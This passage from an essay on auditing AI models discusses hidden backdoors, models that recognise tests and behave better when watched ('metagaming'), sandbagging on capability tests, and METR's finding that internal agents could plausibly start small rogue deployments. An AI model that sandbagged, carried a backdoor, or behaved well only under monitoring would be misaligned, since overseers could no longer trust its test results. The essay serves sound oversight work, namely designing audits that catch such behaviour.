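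An auditor with the weights might notice the extra step. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also proved a stronger result for certain simple networks, where the contractor hides the secret in the random numbers that training starts from. If a particular mathematical problem is as hard as experts believe, no efficient test can distinguish these from ordinary random numbers, even with full access to the weights and training data.

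These proofs concern a skilled and dishonest maker who plants a backdoor on purpose, so they do not imply that the faults of ordinary models are undetectable. Evaluation awareness learned in training has no secret key, and something as ordinary as an e-mail address may trigger it. The stronger result does not cover large language models in general. However, the proofs do rule out any guarantee, based only on tests of the finished model, that it has no backdoor.

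An auditor who needs more confidence has to examine how the model was made. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, an AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of it, although less precisely than when they were common. Reading the data would not expose doctored random numbers, so the auditor would also have to supply those numbers or supervise how they are generated.

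### Realistic tests, real use, internals and earlier versions

Auditors can respond to evaluation awareness by making tests more realistic, but this is hard to do well. In April 2026 the UK institute put an AI agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still named the institute and identified one of its human operators, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. Realism can also be dangerous. Live internet access made the July test more realistic but put a real software maintainer within the model's reach. Replaying real customers' tasks with simulated tools is safer, though some models will detect the simulation.

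Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors cannot trust test environments alone and need to sample the model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems. An unreleased model has no customer interactions to sample, and a random sample will probably miss a rare disaster. Steinhardt's objection is a good reason to keep testing before release, but it does not weaken Chiodo's case for checking after release whether the test results held up.

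Even real use may not show how a model behaves without monitoring. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a broad category that includes a model following instructions because a monitor might catch a violation. Such a model can do this without deciding whether it is being tested. A sample of monitored conversations therefore supports conclusions only about monitored use, and the developer should not use it to justify switching the monitor off.

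Examining a model's internals can help auditors measure how test awareness affects its behaviour. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* locates the activity associated with test awareness in open models and turns it up or down. This changed how safely the models behaved, but the effect varied between models. An auditor with white-box access could rerun the same tests with this activity turned down, and treat any increase in bad behaviour as a sign that the original result was too favourable. Deleting sentences about a test from the model's written reasoning is easier but may achieve little. Jonnalagadda (2026) cites a study of open models in which adding or removing such sentences had a limited effect on behaviour.

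Internal readings can be wrong too. In the sandbagging game, harmless double negatives triggered the deception detectors. When Goyal and colleagues tried their lie detectors on unfamiliar kinds of lie, deeper access did not always improve the results.

Auditors could also test copies of the model saved earlier in training. If an early copy breaks a rule and a later one stops just as it starts to recognise tests, the improvement is suspect. If the model's behaviour improves while its ability to recognise tests stays the same, better training is the more likely explanation. But an early copy can't reveal a fault that the last stage of training introduced, so this method is better for explaining a good result than for replacing a test of the final model.

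Auditors of a released chatbot should start with a random sample of its real conversations. Before a release, they should run the same tests with and without clues that the model is being tested, and also measure the model's internal activity if the developer allows it.

### Wording a conclusion when awareness is possible

If an auditor cannot rule out awareness, the conclusion should describe what the model did in the tests and state separately how far that applies to ordinary use. Suppose a model commits no serious violation in 3,000 simulated tasks, and internal readings link awareness of a test to its choices in 43% of them. The auditor could write:

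The model committed no serious violation in 3,000 simulated tasks. In 1,290 of these, internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, and the readings may have missed other cases. We do not know whether the model would behave as well in use when it did not think it was being tested.

The auditor could add that the other 1,710 tasks put an upper bound of about 1 in 570 on the failure rate, instead of 1 in 1,000. But that figure assumes those tasks were as likely to provoke a violation as real use is. This may well be false, because the tasks most likely to provoke a violation are often the ones that look most like tests.

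Recent models seldom mention evaluation awareness, even when their behaviour changes. Rather than reporting that "the model showed no sign of evaluation awareness", it is better for an auditor to state how they looked for it and how often that method finds it in a model known to have it.

When a model fails a test of ability, the auditor should write "The model did not complete the task, even after we trained it on correct examples" rather than that the model "cannot" do it. The first wording is more accurate and shows that the auditor made a serious attempt to rule out sandbagging. A violation needs less qualification. The auditor should report it with anything the model wrote about being in a simulation, and still count it as a failure.

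## Reviewing the developer's own evidence

An auditor often has to judge a test that somebody else ran, because repeating it can be impractical. The model may have changed since then, the patient records may have to stay in the hospital that supplied them, or the test may have occupied thousands of chips for a month. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that an exact repeat may also expose trade secrets and that a model's answers vary from run to run. Some claims don't rest on a single test. If a company states that AI has not yet doubled the pace of its research, the evidence consists of internal records, surveys and staff opinion, and the auditor has to judge how well they support the claim.

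### Working backwards from the conclusion

Suppose the sepsis developer hands over a 60-page file that reports 82 early warnings per 100 cases. The auditor traces that figure back through a table and a spreadsheet to thousands of patient records, checking at each stage what somebody did to the numbers. Even small mistakes can favour the developer. When METR checked a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

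The auditor then reruns a sample of the tests, which can expose errors in the original code that a description of the method would not reveal. If 20 of the developer's 400 reported results are wrong, rerunning 60 at random gives a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance falls to 15%, even though the whole conclusion may depend on that result. So the auditor should also choose some results deliberately. The Frontier Model Forum suggests those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

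Neither step can reveal a test that the developer left out of the file. Accountants look for such omissions by also working in the other direction, picking deliveries from the warehouse log and checking that each one reached the accounts. For a model, a good place to start is a list the developer keeps for another purpose, such as the record of jobs run on its computers. If that record lists 15 evaluations of the sepsis model and the file contains 12, the auditor asks for the other three.

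The people who did the work may be able to explain the gap in minutes. It helps to interview them separately and ask each one which result surprised them and which test they would have run with another month. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which criticizes an Anthropic staff survey, calls for a third party, rather than the company, to question employees and managers. Written questions are also useful because they put the company on record, though the answers are still the company's own claims. METR (2025) had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its own test results were not misleading.

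The auditor should also form an independent estimate from the raw data, ideally before studying the developer's conclusion, because an auditor who already knows the developer's figure will find it easy to accept each judgment call that leads to it.

### Effective challenge in banks

American banks have had formal guidance on this kind of review since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told them how to manage the risk of faulty models. According to an opinion article in American Banker, banks' models before the 2008 financial crisis underestimated how closely losses would move together in a crisis, and nobody independent challenged the models enough.

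The central idea of the 2011 guidance was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who are objective, know enough to identify a model's limits and can get it changed. Such review depends on incentives, competence and influence. Influence is the easiest to overlook, but even an honest, expert review may achieve nothing if the head of lending can ignore it.

A bank's validators first check whether the model makes sense by examining its assumptions, its data and the tests its developers ran. They keep monitoring it in use and may compare it with an alternative model. They also compare its predictions with what happened. If a model gave 1,000 borrowers each a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, about 20 should default in that time. If 35 do, either the model is wrong or something like a recession hit many borrowers at once, and the validators have to find out which.

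In April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) still covers a model's conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes, and a summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists effective independent challenge. But the OCC states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow the guidance, which it expects to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, though the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them.

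### Approved models that understated risk

German banks' risk models still underestimated risk after the banks had reviewed them and a supervisor had approved them. From 2007, the banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against losses. The lower a model's estimate of a borrower's chance of default, the less capital the bank needed. A supervisor had to approve each model and delayed approval until it was comfortable that the model was reliable. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested whether the approved models understated risk.

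The comparison was possible because banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as approvals came through. A company might have loans from two banks when only the first had an approved model for its loan. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affected how much capital it needed. The first bank's estimate was typically 22–29% lower, so if the second bank put the chance at 1%, the first would put it between 0.71% and 0.78%. A recession can't explain this gap, because both estimates were for the same company in the same year.

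The estimates were also below the actual default rates. In a rough calculation, Behn and colleagues found that using the actual rates would have raised the required capital on these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The understatement was worst where a low estimate saved a bank the most. It was also worse where the rules left more of the calculation to the bank.

The supervisors had a hard job, since many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Comparing a bank's estimates before and after approval would not have helped, because estimates for existing borrowers barely changed. But in 2009, banks' estimates understated risk by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. An approval based only on a model's past performance can miss this, so somebody has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes.

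The banks had better information than they reported. They charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, and their interest rates predicted defaults better than the official estimates did. Behn and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements, though they accept that others are possible. An auditor can learn from this without knowing the banks' motives. If a company gives its reviewer one estimate and runs its business on another, the auditor should ask for the estimate the business uses.

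### Florida's hurricane models

A bank's validators can see everything because they work for the bank. Florida has a harder task because it reviews models that belong to outside companies and contain trade secrets. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, the industry increasingly used computer simulations of storms to set homeowners' premiums, but the companies that built the simulations kept much of their workings secret. In 1995 the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to review the models. Its members include specialists in insurance, statistics, meteorology, engineering and computing.

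An insurer that uses a model to justify the hurricane part of its home insurance rates has to use one that the commission has accepted. The review works roughly like this:

1. The commission publishes its standards and regularly revises them.
2. The modelling company files a public document that explains how its model meets each standard. It also completes standard forms, some of which ask every company for results on the same hypothetical storm.
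3. A team of outside specialists visits the company, examines the source code and other secret material, and questions the staff who built the model.
4. The company answers the commission's questions, in a closed session where they involve trade secrets. State law exempts those secrets from disclosure as public records.
5. The commission votes on the standards, and a model has to meet all of them.

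One standard requires a model's simulations of storms, building damage and insurance losses each to be sound on their own. Otherwise, a model that exaggerated wind speeds and underestimated damage could match past losses but badly mispredict losses from the next storm. The sepsis auditor could use the same rule, because a good overall score may come from two errors that happen to cancel out in one hospital.

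This arrangement shows that a state can inspect a secret model closely without making it public. Companies cooperate because insurers can't use an unaccepted model to justify their rates, whereas an AI developer that turns METR away can keep selling its products. But acceptance means only that a model met the standards. Severe hurricanes are too rare to test its predictions quickly, and accepted models can estimate quite different losses for the same houses.

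### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI at Anthropic, almost entirely by reviewing the developer's own evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

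Anthropic gave METR data on several stages of training, the computing power each stage used, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It also shared its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Forecasts are especially useful because, like the German banks' interest rates, they are numbers a company needs for its own planning.

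*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. METR therefore reviewed the developer's evidence without checking it against the models themselves.

The records still contained information that no outsider could have measured. Anthropic told METR when each model became available to most of its employees, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Mowshowitz points out that, with public models alone, one could argue that ability had jumped once and then progressed at the old pace. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

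METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast it had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
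| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, which also draws on unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. METR judged that most of the alternatives in the second row fitted the data about equally well, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects the uncertainty in the benchmark-based estimate.

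The lower figure in the third row has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR reported both explanations. Most but not all of the team accepted the overall judgment that progress was about twice as fast as before. Readers cannot fully check that judgment because of Anthropic's redactions.

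The acceleration is more certain than its cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

In informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. In a survey it had published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR, 2026).

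Even so, the 12 and the 2 might both be roughly right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this project, explains how. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

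speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in experiments)

If experiments don't speed up, labour has to speed up four to nine times, which is the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. The result is close to what the staff reported, but this is weak confirmation because the polls were informal and different assumptions would give a very different number.

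### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The factor of two matters because Anthropic had written it into its own safety policy. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, progress counts as dramatically accelerated if it runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

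Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", fairly stated its best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold. A reader could easily have assumed that the true figure was 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

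Anthropic gave investors a different impression. According to Cotra, the company stated in an early November filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic had already met it. This reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR measured the acceleration against an earlier period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate.

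An auditor can find differences like these only by reading both versions. METR has been able to do this since at least its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. When Anthropic revised a later report during a review, METR (2026) published its assessments of the original and revised versions and listed how the assessments differed. Without the first assessment, readers would not know what had been wrong with the original report.

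METR's critical review of the February 2026 risk report also considered whether the conclusion was right separately from whether Anthropic had supported it. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would automate research with catastrophic results. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as 17% of all staff could disagree.

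METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An auditor who reported only "we agree" would have let a bad argument pass, and Anthropic might have used the same argument for a more capable model.

### Four companies in one month

METR's earlier report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used a different mix of evidence. For the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally.

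METR combined this evidence with its own tests and considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but not ones highly robust against security measures. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could keep their secrets out of the public report but had no right to approve it.

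METR could test the models, so its findings about their abilities depended less on what the companies told it. But it had only a month for four companies, and it needed internal records going back to 2024 to see how fast Anthropic was improving, which no test of a single model would have shown.

Reviewing several developers at once makes missing evidence easier to notice. If three companies can produce a log of what their agents did and the fourth cannot, the gap is obvious, whereas an auditor who visits only the fourth may assume that nobody keeps such logs.

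### Missing records and borrowed questions

A reviewer sees only the records that exist and that the developer agrees to show. According to Bot Mutiny, partway through the autumn assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, but it disclosed the change, so readers know that nobody has checked. A record that never existed is harder to notice. If the sepsis developer never logged which alerts the nurses dismissed, its files can't show how often the nurses had good reason to dismiss them.

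The auditor may also adopt the developer's framing of the question. METR's main measure came from Anthropic. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. If Anthropic's models were improving quickly on those tasks but slowly on open-ended work, this measure would exaggerate their progress. METR acknowledged that the link to wider abilities was uncertain.

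An auditor can test how much the developer's choices matter by replacing them. METR did this when it added other developers' models, and its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. An auditor can also change the starting date, or give the raw data to a colleague who has not read the developer's report. If the colleague reaches a very different figure, the report may have influenced the auditor.

People who rely on an audit usually can't see the data, but they can compare the audit with the developer's report. If both have the same headings, measures and comparisons, the auditor may have asked only the questions that the developer had already chosen to answer.

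## Writing the opinion and deciding what is published

After weighing the evidence, an auditor has to commit to a conclusion that a hospital's purchasing committee will understand as intended. Financial auditors use four standard forms of opinion, which also work well for models. The choice among them depends on whether the auditor found a fault, whether evidence is missing, and how much of the claim the problem affects.

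### Four forms of opinion

Suppose the developer claims that version 4.2 of its sepsis model gives early warning in at least 80 of every 100 cases on a hospital's adult wards. Depending on the evidence, the auditor could write:

| Form | When it fits | Draft opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence is sufficient and the claim holds | Version 4.2 met the criterion on adult wards from January to June 2026. It gave early warning in 840 of 1,000 sepsis cases (95% interval 82% to 86%). |
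| Qualified | A fault or a gap in the evidence affects a limited part of the claim | Version 4.2 met the criterion except on surgical wards, where it gave early warning in 122 of 200 cases (61%). |
| Adverse | The fault undermines the claim as a whole | Version 4.2 did not meet the criterion. It gave early warning in 740 of 1,000 cases (95% interval 71% to 77%). |
| Disclaimer (a refusal to conclude) | Too much evidence is missing | We give no opinion on version 4.2. The developer did not supply the times of the alerts, so we could not tell early warnings from late ones. |

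The unqualified and qualified drafts could describe the same 1,000 patients. If the model caught 122 of 200 cases on the surgical ward and 718 of 800 on the other wards, it caught 840 overall. The opinion is unqualified if the criterion applies to the hospital as a whole and qualified if it applies to each ward. Even in an unqualified opinion, the auditor should print the surgical figure next to the overall one, because a surgeon needs it more than the hospital average.

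Sometimes the auditor has all the records and still can't tell whether the claim holds. With 810 early warnings in 1,000 cases, the 95% interval runs from 79% to 83%, which includes rates below the criterion. Excluding those rates would take about 5,900 cases if the observed rate stayed at 81%. An auditor who can't get that many should report that the result is inconclusive.

A developer that expects an adverse opinion may prefer a disclaimer. If it withholds the times of the alerts, the auditor reports "no opinion" instead of "did not meet the criterion". The auditor should therefore state what evidence is missing and who withheld it. A buyer should treat a disclaimer as a failure to support the claim, not as a neutral result.

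METR doesn't use these labels, but its critical review of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026 resembles an adverse opinion on the argument. Its November review resembles a qualified opinion, because METR accepted Anthropic's finding of low risk but not its position on the early warning threshold. Standard labels would make such reviews easier to compare, although some people might read only the label.

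### What the report has to state

A reader can weigh an opinion only by knowing what the auditor did and what could have influenced the result. For the unqualified opinion above, the front page might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives early warning of sepsis on the adult wards of one hospital |
| Criterion | At least 80 of every 100 cases, before a clinician starts treatment; the hospital chose this threshold |
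| Version | 4.2, with the fingerprint of its weights file and an alert threshold of 6 |
| Access | The list of inputs, time-stamped patient records and four staff interviews; no access to the weights |
| Tests | 1,000 sepsis cases, drawn at random from January to June 2026 |
| Funding | The hospital paid $60,000; the auditor does no other work for the developer |
| Limits | No tests on children or in the emergency department, and no check of whether nurses respond to alerts |
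| Redactions | The developer removed the list of inputs; the conclusion does not depend on it |
| Lapse | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model, the threshold or the hospital's record system changes |

The limits belong on this page because a committee may not read the later ones. The funding entry should include help in kind, such as free tokens. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used free tokens in its autumn assessment, mostly to analyse data.

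A precise description of what reviewers had access to can show readers that a review deserves considerably less weight than they would otherwise give it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Without that disclosure, a reader who knew that METR had staff inside Anthropic might assume the reviewers had checked the report against the company's records.

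Listing the private evidence also helps, even when the auditor can't reveal its contents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists an internal review of Anthropic's report, some results of internal monitoring, the questions in a staff survey and five passages missing from the public version. A regulator could ask for any of these by name.

Careful wording can sometimes save a finding from redaction. If the sepsis developer insists that its inputs are a trade secret, the auditor can write that the model "uses information recorded after treatment has begun". The hospital then learns why some alerts come late without the auditor revealing the full list of inputs to competitors.

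### Why a conclusion needs an expiry condition

An opinion describes a model at one point in time, but developers keep changing their models. If a vendor releases an update every six weeks and the opinion has a fixed term of a year, the audited version will be in use for about 12% of that term. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

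The expiry condition needs a date, a list of changes that end the opinion early, and a way to detect those changes. A version number alone is not enough, because the model can stay the same while its surroundings change. The hospital might open a cancer ward, or start ordering blood tests later in the day. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. They also suggest extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

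If the opinion lapsed after every small update, the developer might delay a security fix to keep its approval. The auditor can instead keep the 1,000 test cases private and rerun them after each minor update. By the same calculation as before, the new version would still meet the criterion if it caught at least 825 of them. This works for a few updates, but a developer that sees the score each time could gradually tune the model to those cases, so the auditor should regularly replace some of them.

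Some conclusions can reasonably cover models that do not exist yet. In a 2025 report that METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that its assessment of two models also applied to future models within a specified scope. Such a scope is useful if an outsider can tell when a new model falls outside it. In early 2026, while Anthropic was revising a risk report, METR promised to publish an updated review if changes to the public version materially affected METR's opinions.

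A conclusion that states the date it applies to can still become less useful if publication is delayed. METR's finding of low risk concerned Anthropic's models as of 15 July but appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later.

### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The yearly audits of large platforms under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act end in one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor also reaches a conclusion on each obligation, and must explain any case where it could not reach one. If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to report how it will carry them out or why it will not.

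Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. The consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia.

The reports contained both negative and positive conclusions, so paying the auditor did not guarantee a favorable result. But the overall opinions are a poor basis for comparing platforms. Under the Commission's audit rules, one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform that met 49 of 50 obligations gets the same opinion as one that met none. Changes between yearly rounds are also hard to interpret, because a negative conclusion can turn positive when the platform fixes the fault or redefines compliance, or when a new auditor takes a different view. Readers can learn more by comparing the conclusions on each obligation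 and checking whether the definitions stayed the same.

Critics object that platforms can write those definitions themselves. The Act requires some things to be "timely" or "proportionate" without giving a number, and the audit rules have each platform tell the auditor which benchmarks it used to judge its own compliance. An auditor could then confirm that a platform answers complaints within its own deadline without asking whether the deadline is reasonable. The Commission's rules partly address this by letting an auditor who has remarks about a benchmark give a "positive with comments", but this is a weak response to a bad benchmark because it still counts as a finding of compliance.

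Another criticism is that some auditors declined to conclude on obligations that the Commission was investigating at the time. Their motive was reasonable, because the Commission has the power to decide whether a platform broke the law, and a private firm's opinion might soon conflict with its decision. But readers got no conclusion on the obligations most in doubt.

The Commission does not have to accept an auditor's view. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. This was its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. An audit does not have to supply all the proof itself if a regulator can follow it up with its own investigation, but most AI evaluations have no such backing.

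### Who controls publication at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 the developers of the largest models decide by contract what their evaluators may publish. The terms changed quickly that autumn:

| Arrangement | Veto | Redaction | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, under older terms | Yes | Any part | METR disclosed the veto and that Anthropic had made no redactions |
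| METR at Anthropic, under the October terms | No | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | None in the published terms | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

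OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks may be harmless, or even necessary while the company fixes a security flaw, but it can make a warning useless if the model comes out in the meantime. An evaluator should at least print the date the report was ready.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than METR has under its newer terms. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, also restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff.

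A veto is the most dangerous of these powers because it can go unnoticed. If a company commissions five reviews and blocks two, the public sees three and has no reason to suspect there were others. A redaction at least leaves a gap that the evaluator can describe. One remedy is to announce every review when it begins and set a date by which the evaluator will publish either a report or an explanation of why there is none.

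Even so, a company's formal rights do not reliably predict how much it will hide. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. Under the newer terms, which gave it no veto, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from a different METR report, most likely because that assessment drew on far more secret material. Deeper access gives an auditor better evidence, but more of that evidence may be material the company wants to redact.

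### The missing evidence in METR's November report

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research begins with a redaction summary. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to keep secret.

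METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore tell where an argument depends on redacted evidence, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

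The redactions in METR's earlier report on four companies were much less serious. METR could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers can accept many redactions with that assurance, but METR could not give it in the November report.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the unredacted METR safety report. He gave the company until 4 December to hand it over or justify each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

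Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". White gave the same general reason for all the redactions without addressing each one.

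Byrne answered the same day, in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not prevent Anthropic from showing it privately to a committee that scrutinises AI developers. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

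### Confidentiality, disclosure and a restricted reader

Anthropic's case for secrecy is stronger than the usual trade-secret argument. Publishing a passage that explains how the company sped up its research could help competitors do the same, which would worsen the problem METR was investigating. Secrecy also makes access easier to get, since a developer that expected everything to be published would show its evaluators less. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly made the argument about competitors while conceding that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

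The argument for disclosure is that the field is immature. A company's ledgers can stay private because accountants have settled methods for checking them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Researchers can't develop such standards if they can't see the basis for the judgments they have to rely on.

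This objection is especially strong for the November report, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. Secrecy would be much less of a problem if the redacted evidence were a simple count that any competent auditor would get right.

A middle option between full publication and secrecy is to give the complete report to a few people who have a duty to read it. Brundage and colleagues recommend sending it to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The Digital Services Act already lets a platform remove confidential information from its published audit, but requires it to send the complete report to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for each removal.

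Having a board receive the findings is easier for the developer but protects outsiders less. The board can order changes inside the company, but it has a duty to the company and little reason to tell a hospital or a competitor's customers about a fault. A regulator can act for outsiders if its staff understand the evidence and it has the legal power to respond. A parliamentary committee can question ministers and propose laws, but it would probably need technical advisers to understand training data, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

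Anthropic's reasons for withholding the report from the public don't justify refusing Byrne's second request, unless the company believes the committee would leak the report. The committee could reduce that risk by reading it on Anthropic's premises with an adviser whom both sides accept. The adviser could then state publicly whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions.

Redactions could also expire. A training method that would help a competitor in December 2026 may be common knowledge two years later, when publishing it would do little harm. Anthropic could set a date by which it would either release each removed passage or explain why it still needs to be secret. Later release would not inform decisions about the current models, but it would let other researchers check METR's judgment.

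## How a third-party approval can mislead those who rely on it

A seal of approval can leave a buyer worse informed even if no auditor lies. A seal is any mark, such as a certificate or label, that a developer may display after passing an audit. Its value depends on how good the audit is and which developers ask for one.

### A seal that points the wrong way

Suppose 1,000 models are for sale and 100 of them are bad. Most good models sell on their reputation, so only 20% of their developers apply for a seal. Developers of bad models have more to gain from a seal, so 60% of them apply. The audit passes every good model submitted and half the bad ones.

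The audit gives seals to 180 good models and 30 bad ones, so 14% of the approved models are bad, compared with 10% of all models and only 9% of those without a seal. A buyer who knew nothing else should therefore prefer a model without the seal. The audit rejected half of the bad models that applied, but so many applied that the approved group was still worse than average.

A seal is good news only if good models are more likely to have one than bad models are. In this market 20% of good models have it, compared with 30% of bad ones. The general rule is:

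odds that a sealed model is good = odds for any model × (share of good models with a seal ÷ share of bad models with a seal)

The odds for any model are 9 to 1. Multiplying by 20 ÷ 30 lowers them to 6 to 1.

Better detection or a different set of applicants would restore the seal's value:

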